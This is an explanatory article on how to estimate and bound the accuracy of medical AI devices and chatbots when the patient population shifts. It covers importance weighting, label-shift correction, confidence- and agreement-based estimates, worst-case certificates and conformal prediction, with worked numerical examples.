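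The method also fails if the test set contains no older patients, because the formula then divides by zero. Software that skipped the missing group would report 95%, although the true figure could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%.

Companies have to weight their test X-rays by a few chosen traits, such as age, rather than by the whole image. To weight by the whole image, a company could train a classifier to tell its test X-rays from the hospital's and convert the classifier's probabilities into weights. But networks can recognise an X-ray's source almost perfectly, so nearly every test image would get a weight close to zero. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes weighting by slices, which are groups of patients chosen to capture the changes that affect the model's errors. A company that chooses too few traits may leave out the difference that matters, but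 choosing too many sharply reduces the effective sample size.

Doctors confirm a diagnosis in only some patients, which further complicates the estimate. Suppose half of the older patients in an archive are breathless, and the device is right for 75% of these and 95% of the rest, so its accuracy among older patients is 85%. If doctors ordered a confirming CT scan for 80% of the breathless patients but only 20% of the others, accuracy among the scanned patients would be 79%. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this with a second weight, 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient received a diagnosis. They combine the weights with a model that predicts the device's errors from patients' features. In experiments with intensive care records, their estimates were closer to the truth than those that corrected for only one of the two problems.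 Their main assumptions are that outcome probabilities stay the same between hospitals and that the recorded features explain who received a diagnosis. They note that the data cannot directly confirm either one.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, the company should weight the sick and the healthy instead. It doesn't know how many of the hospital's patients are sick, but it can work this out from the share that the device flags:

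share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Under a pure prevalence shift, sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, so prevalence is the only unknown:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a device has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, half of its flags are correct in a test set with 10% prevalence. If it flags 34% of patients at the new hospital, the prevalence there is (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 30%, and about 79% of its flags are correct. The company can calculate any other measure for the new hospital by giving each sick test patient a weight of 3 (30% ÷ 10%) and each healthy one a weight of about 0.78 (70% ÷ 90%).

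*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this method to any number of diagnoses. It uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the device gives each answer for each true condition, to set up equations whose solution is the prevalence of each condition at the new hospital. Every condition that occurs there must also occur in the labelled data. The device must also do better than chance, because at chance level sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the two-diagnosis formula divides by zero. If the device is only slightly better than chance, the estimates are imprecise. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, for example, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of five points in the estimated prevalence.

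*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that some versions use the device's probabilities instead of its flags. Another approach, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the prevalence and uses Bayes' rule to adjust every patient's probability to match it. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the next guess, and the analyst repeats this until the figure stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a method that beats expectation-maximisation, but only on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. Lipton and colleagues also used those two collections, with artificial changes in prevalence, so neither result is much evidence about patients.

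In medicine, the weakest assumption is usually that sick patients look the same everywhere. Suppose the true prevalence at the new hospital is 30%, but the disease there is milder and sensitivity is only 70%. The device flags 28% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 22.5%. The company would still report a sensitivity of 90%.

Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the test images to match the estimated prevalence, then checking whether they still differ from the new hospital's images by more than chance would explain. Images from different hospitals almost certainly will differ because of the equipment, so failing this check reveals little about accuracy. An impossible prevalence estimate is more informative. If the device flags only 6% of patients, the formula gives a prevalence of −5%, so the device's specificity must have changed unless the sample is small.

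### Using the model's own confidence

Networks usually attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities were well calibrated at the new hospital, their average would be the accuracy there, but networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues proposed a different calculation, average thresholded confidence:

1. Run the device on the labelled test patients and record its confidence in each answer.
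2. Find the threshold that leaves as many patients below it as the device got wrong. If it was wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients, 80 must fall below the threshold, which might be 0.70.
3. Run the device on the new hospital's patients and count how many fall below the same threshold. If 310 of 2,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 84.5%.

The method assumes that the number of patients below the threshold will still match the number the device gets wrong at the new hospital, though they need not be the same patients. On most of the benchmarks that Garg and colleagues used, mainly everyday photographs, satellite images and text, the estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. When the new photographs showed varieties of object missing from the training data, the estimates were off by about 7 to 18 points on average. The medical equivalent is a disease subtype missing from the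 training data, and a network can be wrong about it with high confidence.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for many devices. If 5% of patients have a disease, a device that flags nobody is 95% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adapts confidence-based methods to estimate sensitivity, predictive value and AUC. The adapted methods adjust the model's confidence separately for each possible answer, then average several such estimates. The tests included skin-lesion photographs from seven collections not used in training, which makes this one of the few medical trials of the idea.

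Across three classification tasks, their estimates had these average errors:

| Measure | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.1 |
| AUC | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 15.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 24.1 |

A device with an estimated sensitivity of 85% could therefore easily have an actual sensitivity of 70%. These averages may be too pessimistic for a simple device, because two of the three tasks used everyday photographs, one of them with 100 categories. The estimates were more accurate for models that outline organs and lesions on MRI scans. The estimated overlap between the model's outline and an expert's was off by 3.4 points for two-dimensional heart images and 7.7 points for three-dimensional brain and prostate scans.

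Li and colleagues designed their tool for changes of scanner or protocol. They advise users to check that the new patients come from similar regions and demographic groups and have comparable patterns of disease. A hospital with a different kind of patient does not meet those conditions. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

### Agreement between models

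Another approach runs several models on the same patients and measures how often they agree, which requires no diagnoses. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between neural networks often changes from one population to another in the same way as their accuracy. They turned this into a method:

1. Collect several networks trained for the same task. Copies saved at different points in one training run can be enough.
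2. For every pair, measure the share of patients on whom the two agree, first at the test hospital and then at the new one.
3. Fit a straight line to these pairs of figures, after converting them with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

   Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

4. Put the device's accuracy at the test hospital into the same equation in place of the old agreement, and read off its accuracy at the new hospital.

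For example, if a is 0.8 and b is −0.2, an accuracy of 92% at the test hospital gives a predicted accuracy of 82% at the new one. A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others.

The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Nobody has fully explained why it should, and Baek and colleagues found that it did so only for neural networks, not for other kinds of classifier. The agreement figures provide a useful check on this assumption, because the accuracy figures lay close to a line when the agreement figures did and were scattered when the agreement figures were scattered. When the agreement figures lay close to a line, the refined version's average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points.

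The check failed on the Camelyon17 pathology slides, the only hospital images among the benchmarks. The line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, so a company would at least have known not to rely on the predicted accuracy. The predictions were off by 5.5 points on average, which was still better than the 11.9 points for average thresholded confidence.

Passing the check doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Networks trained on data from the same hospitals can learn the same shortcut, such as treating a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax, and then agree with each other while they all miss the condition in untreated patients. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to estimates that use only the device's own outputs. It proposes comparing the device with a reference that also draws on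 a general-purpose foundation model. This should help if the foundation model makes different mistakes, but differences between hospitals also cause problems for some foundation models, such as those used in pathology.

A hospital may only want to know which of several models would work best. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models without labels in three transfers between hospitals. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means that two adjacent models were swapped. This is encouraging for a buyer, but the best of six models may still be unsafe, and estimating performance without labels is an open problem, according to the study.

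### A critic trained to disagree

The methods so far give a best guess, which can be too high or too low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the error instead. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the device on the test hospital's images and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new hospital's. The critic is deliberately simple and works from the device's own internal features or outputs. It represents an alternative set of diagnoses that fits the device's answers at the test hospital but would make the device look bad at the new one. The bound is:

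new error ≤ test error + (disagreement at new hospital − disagreement at test hospital) + sampling allowance

The difference in brackets is the disagreement discrepancy. The allowance depends on the number of labelled test patients, n, the number of unlabelled new patients, m, and the accepted chance of failure, δ:

sampling allowance = √[(n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) ÷ (2nm)]

Suppose the device's error rate was 8% on 1,000 test patients, and the critic disagrees with the device on 1% of those patients and on 16% of 5,000 new ones. The discrepancy is 15 points, and the allowance at 95% confidence is about 8 points. Adding both to the original 8% gives a new error rate that should be at most 31%. This bound is usually much tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' because it only has to hold for this device.

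The bound assumes that the true diagnoses are no less favourable to the device than the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 collections of images, and for models with ordinary kinds of training they found:

| Method | Average error of the prediction, in points | Share of shifts where the true error was no worse than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
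| Critic using the device's outputs | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using its internal features | 28.1 | 100% |

Average thresholded confidence had a smaller average error, but it overestimated accuracy for 70% of the shifts, and by more as the models' true accuracy fell. For a safety decision, the critic's pessimistic estimates seem worth the extra error. The medical evidence again came only from Camelyon17, so the 99% mostly reflects results on everyday objects and satellite images.

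The method works well in the difficult example of the two worlds, where 20% of the new hospital's X-rays showed an unfamiliar pattern. The critic can reverse the device's answer on all of those X-rays without disagreeing with it on any from the test hospital, so the bound rises by about 20 points, enough to cover the possibility that the device is wrong about every one. This works only if the device's network represents the pattern. The bound would be too low if the two hospitals gave different diagnoses to identical images, because no critic could disagree with the device at one hospital and agree with it at the other.

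Training a device to ignore differences between hospitals can also undermine the bound. Some methods do this by penalising internal features that reveal where an image came from, but a critic needs those features. For models trained this way, the bound based on outputs held for only 75% of the shifts. A company that used such a method to make its device more robust might therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

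### Detectors of unfamiliar images

Some devices include an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how closely each image resembles the training data and rejects images that score below a cut-off. The score may be the model's confidence, or it may be based on how far the model's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images. Such a detector can stop a device from analysing a knee X-ray as if it were a chest X-ray, or from analysing an image with light and dark reversed.

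The share of images that pass isn't an estimate of accuracy. A device can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one, such as a technically perfect scan that shows a faint early cancer. More importantly, a population can differ from the test set even if no single patient is unusual. In the age example, older patients make up 20% of the test set and 70% of the new hospital's patients. Each of their X-rays resembles some in the test set, so a detector should accept them, yet accuracy falls from 92% to 84.5%.

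According to *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), an earlier study by the same researchers found that methods that look for individual unfamiliar images could not detect subgroup shifts. The researchers instead propose testing whether groups of images differ systematically. Such a test can reveal that the mix of patients has changed, even if nobody recorded the relevant trait. But it can't show whether the change matters, because a move to a hospital with easier cases would set it off as readily as a move to one with harder cases.

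Detectors can be unreliable even at their own task. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 of them on medical and industrial images and found that how well they detected an artefact (something that doesn't belong in the image) varied with its colour. Detectors based on internal features lost more performance than those based on confidence. A company that tests its detector on skin photographs with dark marks can't assume it will also detect pale ones.

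### What a few hundred diagnoses add

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 X-rays and can afford to confirm the diagnosis for 300 patients, whom it chooses at random. The device is correct for 246 of them, or 82%, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. This estimate requires no assumption about how the hospital resembles any other.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the other 9,700 X-rays to make it more precise. The analyst first predicts, for every patient, the probability that the device is right, perhaps from its confidence. Then:

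estimated accuracy = average prediction for the unlabelled patients + average of (actual result − prediction) for the labelled patients

If the average prediction is 90% for the unlabelled patients and 89% for the labelled ones, the correction is 82% − 89% = −7 points, and the estimate is 83%. The predictions were much too high, but the error could be measured on the labelled patients and subtracted. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

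The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions separate the patients the device gets right from those it gets wrong. If the correlation is 0.5 and the predictions are on the right scale, the margin of error shrinks from 4.3 to about 3.8 points, as if the hospital had confirmed nearly 400 diagnoses instead of 300. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is equivalent to about 12 extra diagnoses. The labelled patients must be a random sample of those on whom the hospital will use the device. Ulichney and Coston point out that the standard method doesn't correct for covariate shift or for doctors' choices about whom to test, so the hospital couldn't use 300 patients who happened to have a CT scan as its sample.

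A few hundred labelled cases can be enough to establish that a device meets a minimum accuracy, provided its true accuracy is well above that minimum. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate that a model with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled cases for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 10%. Showing this for 50 groups at once takes 450 cases in each group, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%.

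Sensitivity is much harder to estimate than accuracy. At a prevalence of 5%, a random sample of 300 patients contains about 15 who are sick. If the device detects 12 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 96%. The hospital could find more sick patients by checking the diagnoses of those the device flagged, but sensitivity also depends on the ones it missed. If the hospital has 10,000 patients, 500 of them sick, a device with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 100 sick patients among the 8,650 people it doesn't flag. A random sample of 200 of those people would include about two of the missed patients.

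## Worst-case guarantees over a range of populations

A company can use a few hundred confirmed diagnoses from one hospital to estimate its device's accuracy there. If it sells to hundreds of hospitals, it would prefer a single guarantee that covers all of them. To get one, it chooses a set of populations and uses its own test patients to calculate an upper limit on the highest error rate the device could have in any of them. The company needs no data from the new hospitals, but the limit holds only for hospitals whose patient populations are in the set.

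### Any subpopulation above a given size

The company can define the set of populations by size, to include every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the test population. A subpopulation here means any part of the test population, whether or not its members share a recorded trait. Suppose a device is wrong for 5% of test patients, and the company wants an upper limit on the error rate in every subpopulation in the set when α = 0.2. In the worst case, all the errors fall within the same fifth of patients, and the error rate there is 5% ÷ 0.2 = 25%.

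The 25% limit also applies to any hospital where no kind of patient is more than five times as common as in the test population, because picking out a fifth of the test patients can make any kind of patient up to five times as common. This limit is very pessimistic, since the worst case is a hospital that disproportionately attracts the patients whom the device gets wrong.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gets a lower worst-case error rate by defining subpopulations only through chosen features, such as age or type of scanner. Suppose these features divide patients into 90% with an error rate of 3% and 10% with an error rate of 23%, which again gives 5% overall. The worst fifth consists of the whole 10% group and an equal number of other patients, so its error rate is (23% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 13%.

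Real features take many values, and the company sees only whether the device was right about each patient, not how often it is wrong about patients like that one. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the worst case in stages:

1. Divide the test patients into several parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other parts to train a second model that predicts the device's error rate from the features.
3. In the part set aside, average the predictions for the share α of patients with the highest predicted error rates.
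4. Correct that average by the difference between the device's actual errors and the predicted ones among those patients.
5. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

The result comes with a confidence interval, but the possible error grows in proportion to 1/α, so small subpopulations need a lot of data. The estimate can also be too low. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) warn in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that the second model may smooth over a rare group with many errors, hiding the patients the calculation is meant to find.

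The company can base α on the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. For a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues set α at 5% to cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, because 5% is the share of the smallest such group. Or the company can fix the highest error rate it will accept and find the smallest α that meets it. Li and colleagues call this α a certificate of robustness. In the example with two groups, if 10% is acceptable, the smallest α is about 29%. Every subpopulation of at least that size that the features can define then has an error rate of 10% or less.

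A device can have a high worst-case error because some patients are harder for anyone to diagnose. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable accuracy differs between groups of patients, which makes it difficult to define the worst case. It also found that none of the training methods it compared, including some designed to help the worst-off group, consistently did better than ordinary training on all the data. A company whose device has a high worst-case error may therefore be unable to reliably reduce it by changing the training method.

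### Populations within a given distance

The company can instead include every population within a certain distance of the test population. Let w be the number of times more common a kind of patient is in the new population than in the test population. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the test population, and ρ is the largest value the company allows. The limit on the error rate follows in three steps:

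1. Let L be 1 if the device is wrong about a patient and 0 if it is right. The new error rate is the average of w × L over the test population.
2. Because w averages 1, the new error rate minus the old one equals the average of (w − 1) × (L − old error rate).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the average of (L − old error rate)². The first of these is at most ρ, and the second is the variance of L.

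Therefore:

new error ≤ old error + √(ρ × variance)

In the reweighting example, the device was wrong for 8% of the test patients, and patients aged 65 or over made up 20% of the test set and 70% of patients at the new hospital. So w is 0.375 for younger patients and 3.5 for older ones, and ρ is 0.80 × 0.625² + 0.20 × 2.5², or about 1.56. The variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The limit on the error rate is therefore about 42%, although the true error rate at the new hospital is 15.5% if the device's error rate within each age group is the same there as in the test set.

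The 8% is an estimate from 1,000 patients. At 95% confidence, the test population's true error rate could be as high as 9.6%, which would raise the limit to about 46%.

A better formula could not lower the 42% limit, because one population at that distance has that error rate. In that population, every patient the device gets wrong is 5.2 times as common as before, and every other patient is 0.63 times as common. The limit is high because the set includes populations that no hospital would see.

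The chi-squared divergence also becomes infinite if the new hospital has any kind of patient who is missing from the test population. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, h, which avoids this problem. It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no kind of patient in common. When e is the old error rate, their limit for simple right-or-wrong errors works out as:

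new error ≤ e + 2h(1 − h²)√(2 − h²) × √[e(1 − e)] + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2e)

If 5% of the new hospital's patients were of an entirely new kind and the rest were unchanged, h would be about 0.16. With an old error rate of 8%, the limit would be 24%, but the actual error rate could be at most 12.6%, even if the device were wrong about every patient of the new kind.

Earlier certificates of this type often required a limit on how sharply a network's errors can change when its input changes slightly, which is impractical to calculate for large networks. The method of Weber and colleagues requires only the mean and variance of the errors on a test set, so a regulator could calculate the certificate without seeing inside the device. They applied it to full-sized image networks and also derived certificates for AUC.

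If the company compares whole medical images, the distance h will be close to 1, because images from different hospitals are easy to tell apart. With an old error rate of 8%, the limit already reaches 100% when h is about 0.85. The company can get a smaller distance by comparing only recorded traits such as age, but it must then assume that nothing else about the patients has changed.

### Limiting the set to named shifts

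A company that makes such an assumption openly can get a much lower limit. Suppose it claims to cover only changes in the mix of ages, up to a population in which 70% are 65 or over. The highest error rate in the set is then 15.5%, or about 19% after allowing for sampling error. The same test results therefore support very different limits (here without sampling error):

| What may change | Limit on the error rate |
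|---|---|
| Anything, within a Hellinger distance of 0.37 | 53% |
| Anything, within a chi-squared divergence of 1.56 | 42% |
| Anything, if no kind of patient becomes more than 3.5 times as common | 28% |
| Only the age mix, with up to 70% of patients 65 or over | 15.5% |

Each of the four sets is just large enough to include the new hospital if only its age mix differs. But if its older patients also have more old scars, as in the earlier variant of the example, the true error rate is 29.5%, above the two lowest limits.

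Subbaswamy and colleagues developed a method for specifying the shift when records are more complicated. The device's manufacturer divides the recorded variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed, those whose distribution may change, and the rest, which depend on the others in the same way as before. The method then searches for the subpopulation of a given size on which the device has the highest error, while keeping the fixed variables distributed as they are in the whole test set.

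One evaluation of this method used a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. Doctors' ordering of a laboratory test could vary, while the patients' demographics and the frequency of sepsis stayed fixed. Doctors had ordered the test for 11% of the 10,000 evaluation patients, who all came from one hospital. In the worst subpopulation containing 39% of these patients, the rate was 23%, the same as at a second hospital in the same network. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, but its accuracy there was close to the worst-case estimate and well within the 95% confidence interval.

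This is a rare check of a worst-case estimate against real patients, but a fairly easy one. The two hospitals had similar patients and differed mainly in the variable the researchers allowed to change. The researchers also used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subpopulation they compared it with. Only 2.1% of patients in the original data had sepsis, so accuracy is a poor measure of how many cases the model missed. Li and colleagues also argue that the proof behind the method's confidence intervals contains errors.

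The analysis gave a usable warning that the model did worst where doctors ordered the test widely instead of selectively, because an order was then weaker evidence of sepsis. But the method can only change how often events already in the data occur. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department.

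Even if the set is limited to subpopulations above a minimum size, it can include absurd ones. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simulated example in which doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the set includes every subpopulation that makes up 20% of patients, then in the worst case every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does.

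One method limits how much the log odds of ordering the test can change. If the company allows a change of up to 0.5 in either direction, the share tested can range from 62% to 82% among the sick and from 18% to 38% among the healthy. A doctor can judge whether those ranges are realistic. The company can then add similar limits for other variables, such as age, and search for the most harmful combination of changes.

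Thams and colleagues speed up the search by approximating the change in error with a quadratic formula, which is accurate only for fairly small shifts. They tested it on a network that classified computer-generated faces as male or female, with 31 quantities that could change. The shifts they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, slightly less than the drop to 86.3% that the formula predicted. Overestimating the drop is the safer error, but the example isn't medical, and the approximation doesn't guarantee a limit on how far accuracy can fall.

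### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of controlling errors without assuming anything about the model. The device gives a list of possible diagnoses for each patient, and the guarantee concerns how often the list includes the true one. For a 90% guarantee:

1. Collect n calibration patients with confirmed diagnoses who took no part in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the device assigned to the true diagnosis.
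3. Rank the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1). With 999 patients, this is the 900th.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would have a score no higher than that. If the 900th score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new patient and the calibration patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists could include the true diagnosis for 95% of younger patients and only 70% of older ones.

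Patients at a different hospital aren't exchangeable with the calibration patients. Suppose the lists omit the true diagnosis as often as the device was wrong in the reweighting example. Then 92% of the lists include the true diagnosis in the test population, but only 84.5% do at the new hospital.

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a weighted version of conformal prediction for covariate shift in 2019. It gives each calibration score the same weight as in importance weighting, so scores from older patients count for more. The lists grow until they include the true diagnosis often enough in the new population. The method also counts the new patient as a possible failure, with a weight of their own. If only five of 1,000 calibration patients are older, each older patient at the new hospital has about 12% of the total weight. That exceeds the 8% that a 92% guarantee allows for failures, so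 the list for every older patient has to contain every possible diagnosis, which is valid but useless to a doctor.

A company can cover a whole set of hospitals by making the device's lists of possible diagnoses longer from the start. If no kind of patient is more than 3.5 times as common at any of these hospitals as in the company's own population, the share of lists that omit the true diagnosis can't be more than 3.5 times as large either. To guarantee that at least 92% of lists include the true diagnosis at every hospital in the set, the company would calibrate for about 97.7% in its own population.

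### Recent tests of these guarantees

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, tested whether a related guarantee holds when the mix of cases changes. Their method, CERTA, is for hospitals that want to run a compressed copy of a large language model on cheaper hardware. The copy accepts or rejects statements extracted from published case reports, but passes the decision to the full model if the scores for its two possible answers are too close. CERTA sets the cut-off so that, with 90% confidence, the copy disagrees with the full model on at most 5% of the decisions it keeps.

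The study covered 11 models and 2,500 decisions, half of them for calibration. On the other half, disagreement stayed at or below 3.9%. Lazem and Teahan then kept the cut-offs fixed and varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50%. At every mix, the highest disagreement rate among the models exceeded the 5% target, ranging from 5.7% to 9.5%. When they set separate cut-offs for acceptances and rejections, the highest rate ranged from 2.7% to 3.9%.

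With separate cut-offs, three models had to pass every rejection to the full model, in one case because the copy had rejected only four calibration decisions, far too few for certification. The guarantee covers only agreement with the full model, so a decision that both models get wrong counts as a success.

CERTA groups decisions by the copy's answer, so its guarantee holds at a new hospital only if the rejections there resemble the earlier ones. A diagnostic device's flags would not meet this condition if the disease's prevalence changed, because a smaller share of flags are correct when the disease is rarer. A company should instead group patients by whether they have the disease. If sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%, the error rate is then at most 10% at any prevalence, provided that sick patients resemble the earlier sick patients and healthy patients resemble the earlier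 healthy ones.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal methods to flag likely errors in medical summaries written by a language model. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that the software hadn't flagged. With 350 calibration documents, this means choosing the cut-off that flags the fewest sentences while leaving no more than 51 documents with an unflagged error. Across five collections of documents, the average rate on test documents was between 5.7% and 12.8%. A second guarantee, also with a target of 15%, covers important content that a summary leaves out. On average, the software missed between 2.0% and 10.4% of these omissions.

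These results confirm that the method works when its assumption holds. The researchers split each collection at random, which made the calibration and test documents exchangeable, and they advise recalibrating on local examples in any new setting. A change in summary length alone could break the guarantee. Summaries averaged about five sentences for chest X-ray reports and 36 for hospital discharges. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of containing an unflagged error, about 5% of the short summaries would contain at least one, compared with 30% of the long ones.

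In their study of certified guardrails, Priye and colleagues compared two kinds of shift using software that sorts typed requests by topic and answers only when its confidence is high enough. They aimed for 90% of its answers to be correct. They first raised the share of requests that fit none of the known topics to 30%, which is a prevalence shift. With the original confidence cut-offs, only 75.3% of answers were correct. Weighting the calibration data by the exact change in prevalence raised this to 93.5%, but the software then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, which missed the target.

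They then simulated a concept shift by turning some confident, correct answers into errors. Weighting can't help here because the requests stay the same. When they changed 5% of these answers, recalibrating on new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, with the software answering 51.7% of requests. When they changed 10%, no cut-off passed, so the software answered nothing.

The percentages come from typed requests and artificial shifts, so they don't apply to medical devices. Medical devices would still need new labels after a concept shift, because that requirement follows from the mathematics.

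### Whether the real population is in the set

A worst-case certificate is useful only to a hospital whose patients fall within the set, and nobody can confirm from unlabelled data that they do. In the example of the two worlds, a set could include world A and exclude world B, and the new hospital's X-rays would look the same in either world. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case figure may be "overly optimistic and misleading" if the chosen shifts leave out an important real change.

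Some assumption is unavoidable without diagnoses from the new hospital, and a certificate at least states it explicitly. A hospital can compare its age mix or its rate of test ordering with the stated range. It can't check in the same way whether its older patients have more old scars, but confirmed diagnoses can show that the certificate's limit on the error rate is wrong. If the true error rate were 29.5%, a random sample of 300 patients would give a margin of error of about five percentage points, easily small enough to reject a limit of 15.5%.

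Regulators can also check a proposed set against past failures by turning the chi-squared formula around:

ρ ≥ (change in error rate)² ÷ variance

When Chapagai and colleagues moved their edema classifier from NIH to Stanford, the share of cases it missed rose from 57.6% to 99.2%. An increase that large requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.71 between the two groups of edema patients. A certificate that allowed a divergence of only 0.5 among sick patients would therefore not have covered this move.

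Named shifts are easier to check for realism than distances are. A radiologist can say whether 70% of a hospital's patients might be over 65, but has no way to judge whether a divergence of 1.56 is realistic. But a list of named shifts, like a written specification, can leave out whatever the device handles badly. The company therefore shouldn't choose the set of shifts alone, and the choice should come before anyone sees which limits the device can meet.

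## Devices that accept open-ended language

The guarantees so far cover inputs that someone can collect and compare, such as X-rays or ages. Some newer devices accept patients' own words instead. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a large language model, a network that produces text in reply to text. The chatbot asks people about their symptoms, then advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

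The company can't list every input it needs to test. If ten facts are relevant to a patient's illness and the patient may mention or omit each one, there are 1,024 possible accounts, even before counting differences in wording. Patients also don't omit facts at random. One may be too embarrassed to mention a symptom, and another may not know that a herbal remedy can interact with a drug. Patients at two clinics could be the same age and have equally severe diseases, yet send the chatbot very different messages because they differ in dialect, literacy or willingness to confide.

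The messages also depend on what the chatbot has already written. The probability of a whole conversation is the product, over all its turns, of:

(probability of the user's message, given everything so far) × (probability of the chatbot's reply, given everything so far)

The company controls only the chatbot's replies, but changing the chatbot also changes the messages users send, because they are now answering different questions. The old test conversations then come from the wrong distribution, even if the users are the same people.

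In principle, importance weighting could correct for this. Each stored conversation would get a weight equal to the new chatbot's probability of writing the stored replies, divided by the old chatbot's. But the ratios for individual replies multiply over the conversation. If each reply multiplied the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the effective sample size of 1,000 conversations would be about 107 after ten replies and 12 after twenty. Real ratios would usually vary far more, since two versions of a chatbot seldom write the same sentence.

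Hospitals take X-rays routinely, so a hospital can send a company thousands of them before installing a device. Conversations with a medical chatbot don't exist until people use it. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data therefore can't be applied before the chatbot is installed, unless the company runs a pilot or substitutes other records, such as calls to a nurse.

### Why defining a distribution is not enough

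A statistician could still define a distribution of conversations, for example by taking any collection of test conversations and giving each the same probability. The chatbot's error rate and its confidence interval then have exact meanings.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that testing a chatbot on stored conversations doesn't establish how it will perform in use. Future messages depend on users' choices, the chatbot's replies, the interface design and the surrounding workflow. Stored conversations alone aren't enough to identify the process that will produce the next ones. A company therefore can't defend a benchmark average as a guarantee unless it has a separate reason to believe that its test conversations represent the intended use.

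Suppose a medical chatbot gives no unsafe advice in 3,000 test conversations. At 95% confidence, its rate of unsafe advice is below 0.1% for conversations sampled the same way. But suppose 10% of real users write in a dialect missing from the test, and the chatbot gives 5% of them unsafe advice. The overall rate is then at least 0.5%, five times that bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly.

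Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Draelos and colleagues in which four public chatbots each answered 222 medical questions from patients. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe. These figures show that the chatbots can give harmful advice, but not how often they do so in routine use.

Every medical test relies on future patients resembling past ones, but a hospital can compare its X-rays with the company's, and the X-rays don't change in response to the device. The argument shows only that measuring a chatbot's error rate can't rule out that the real rate is far from the measured one, not that it will be.

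Mukundan and colleagues accept that assuming a particular distribution of inputs may be justified in a bounded workflow. For other uses, they recommend testing plausible scenarios and making narrower claims that state which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions they cover.

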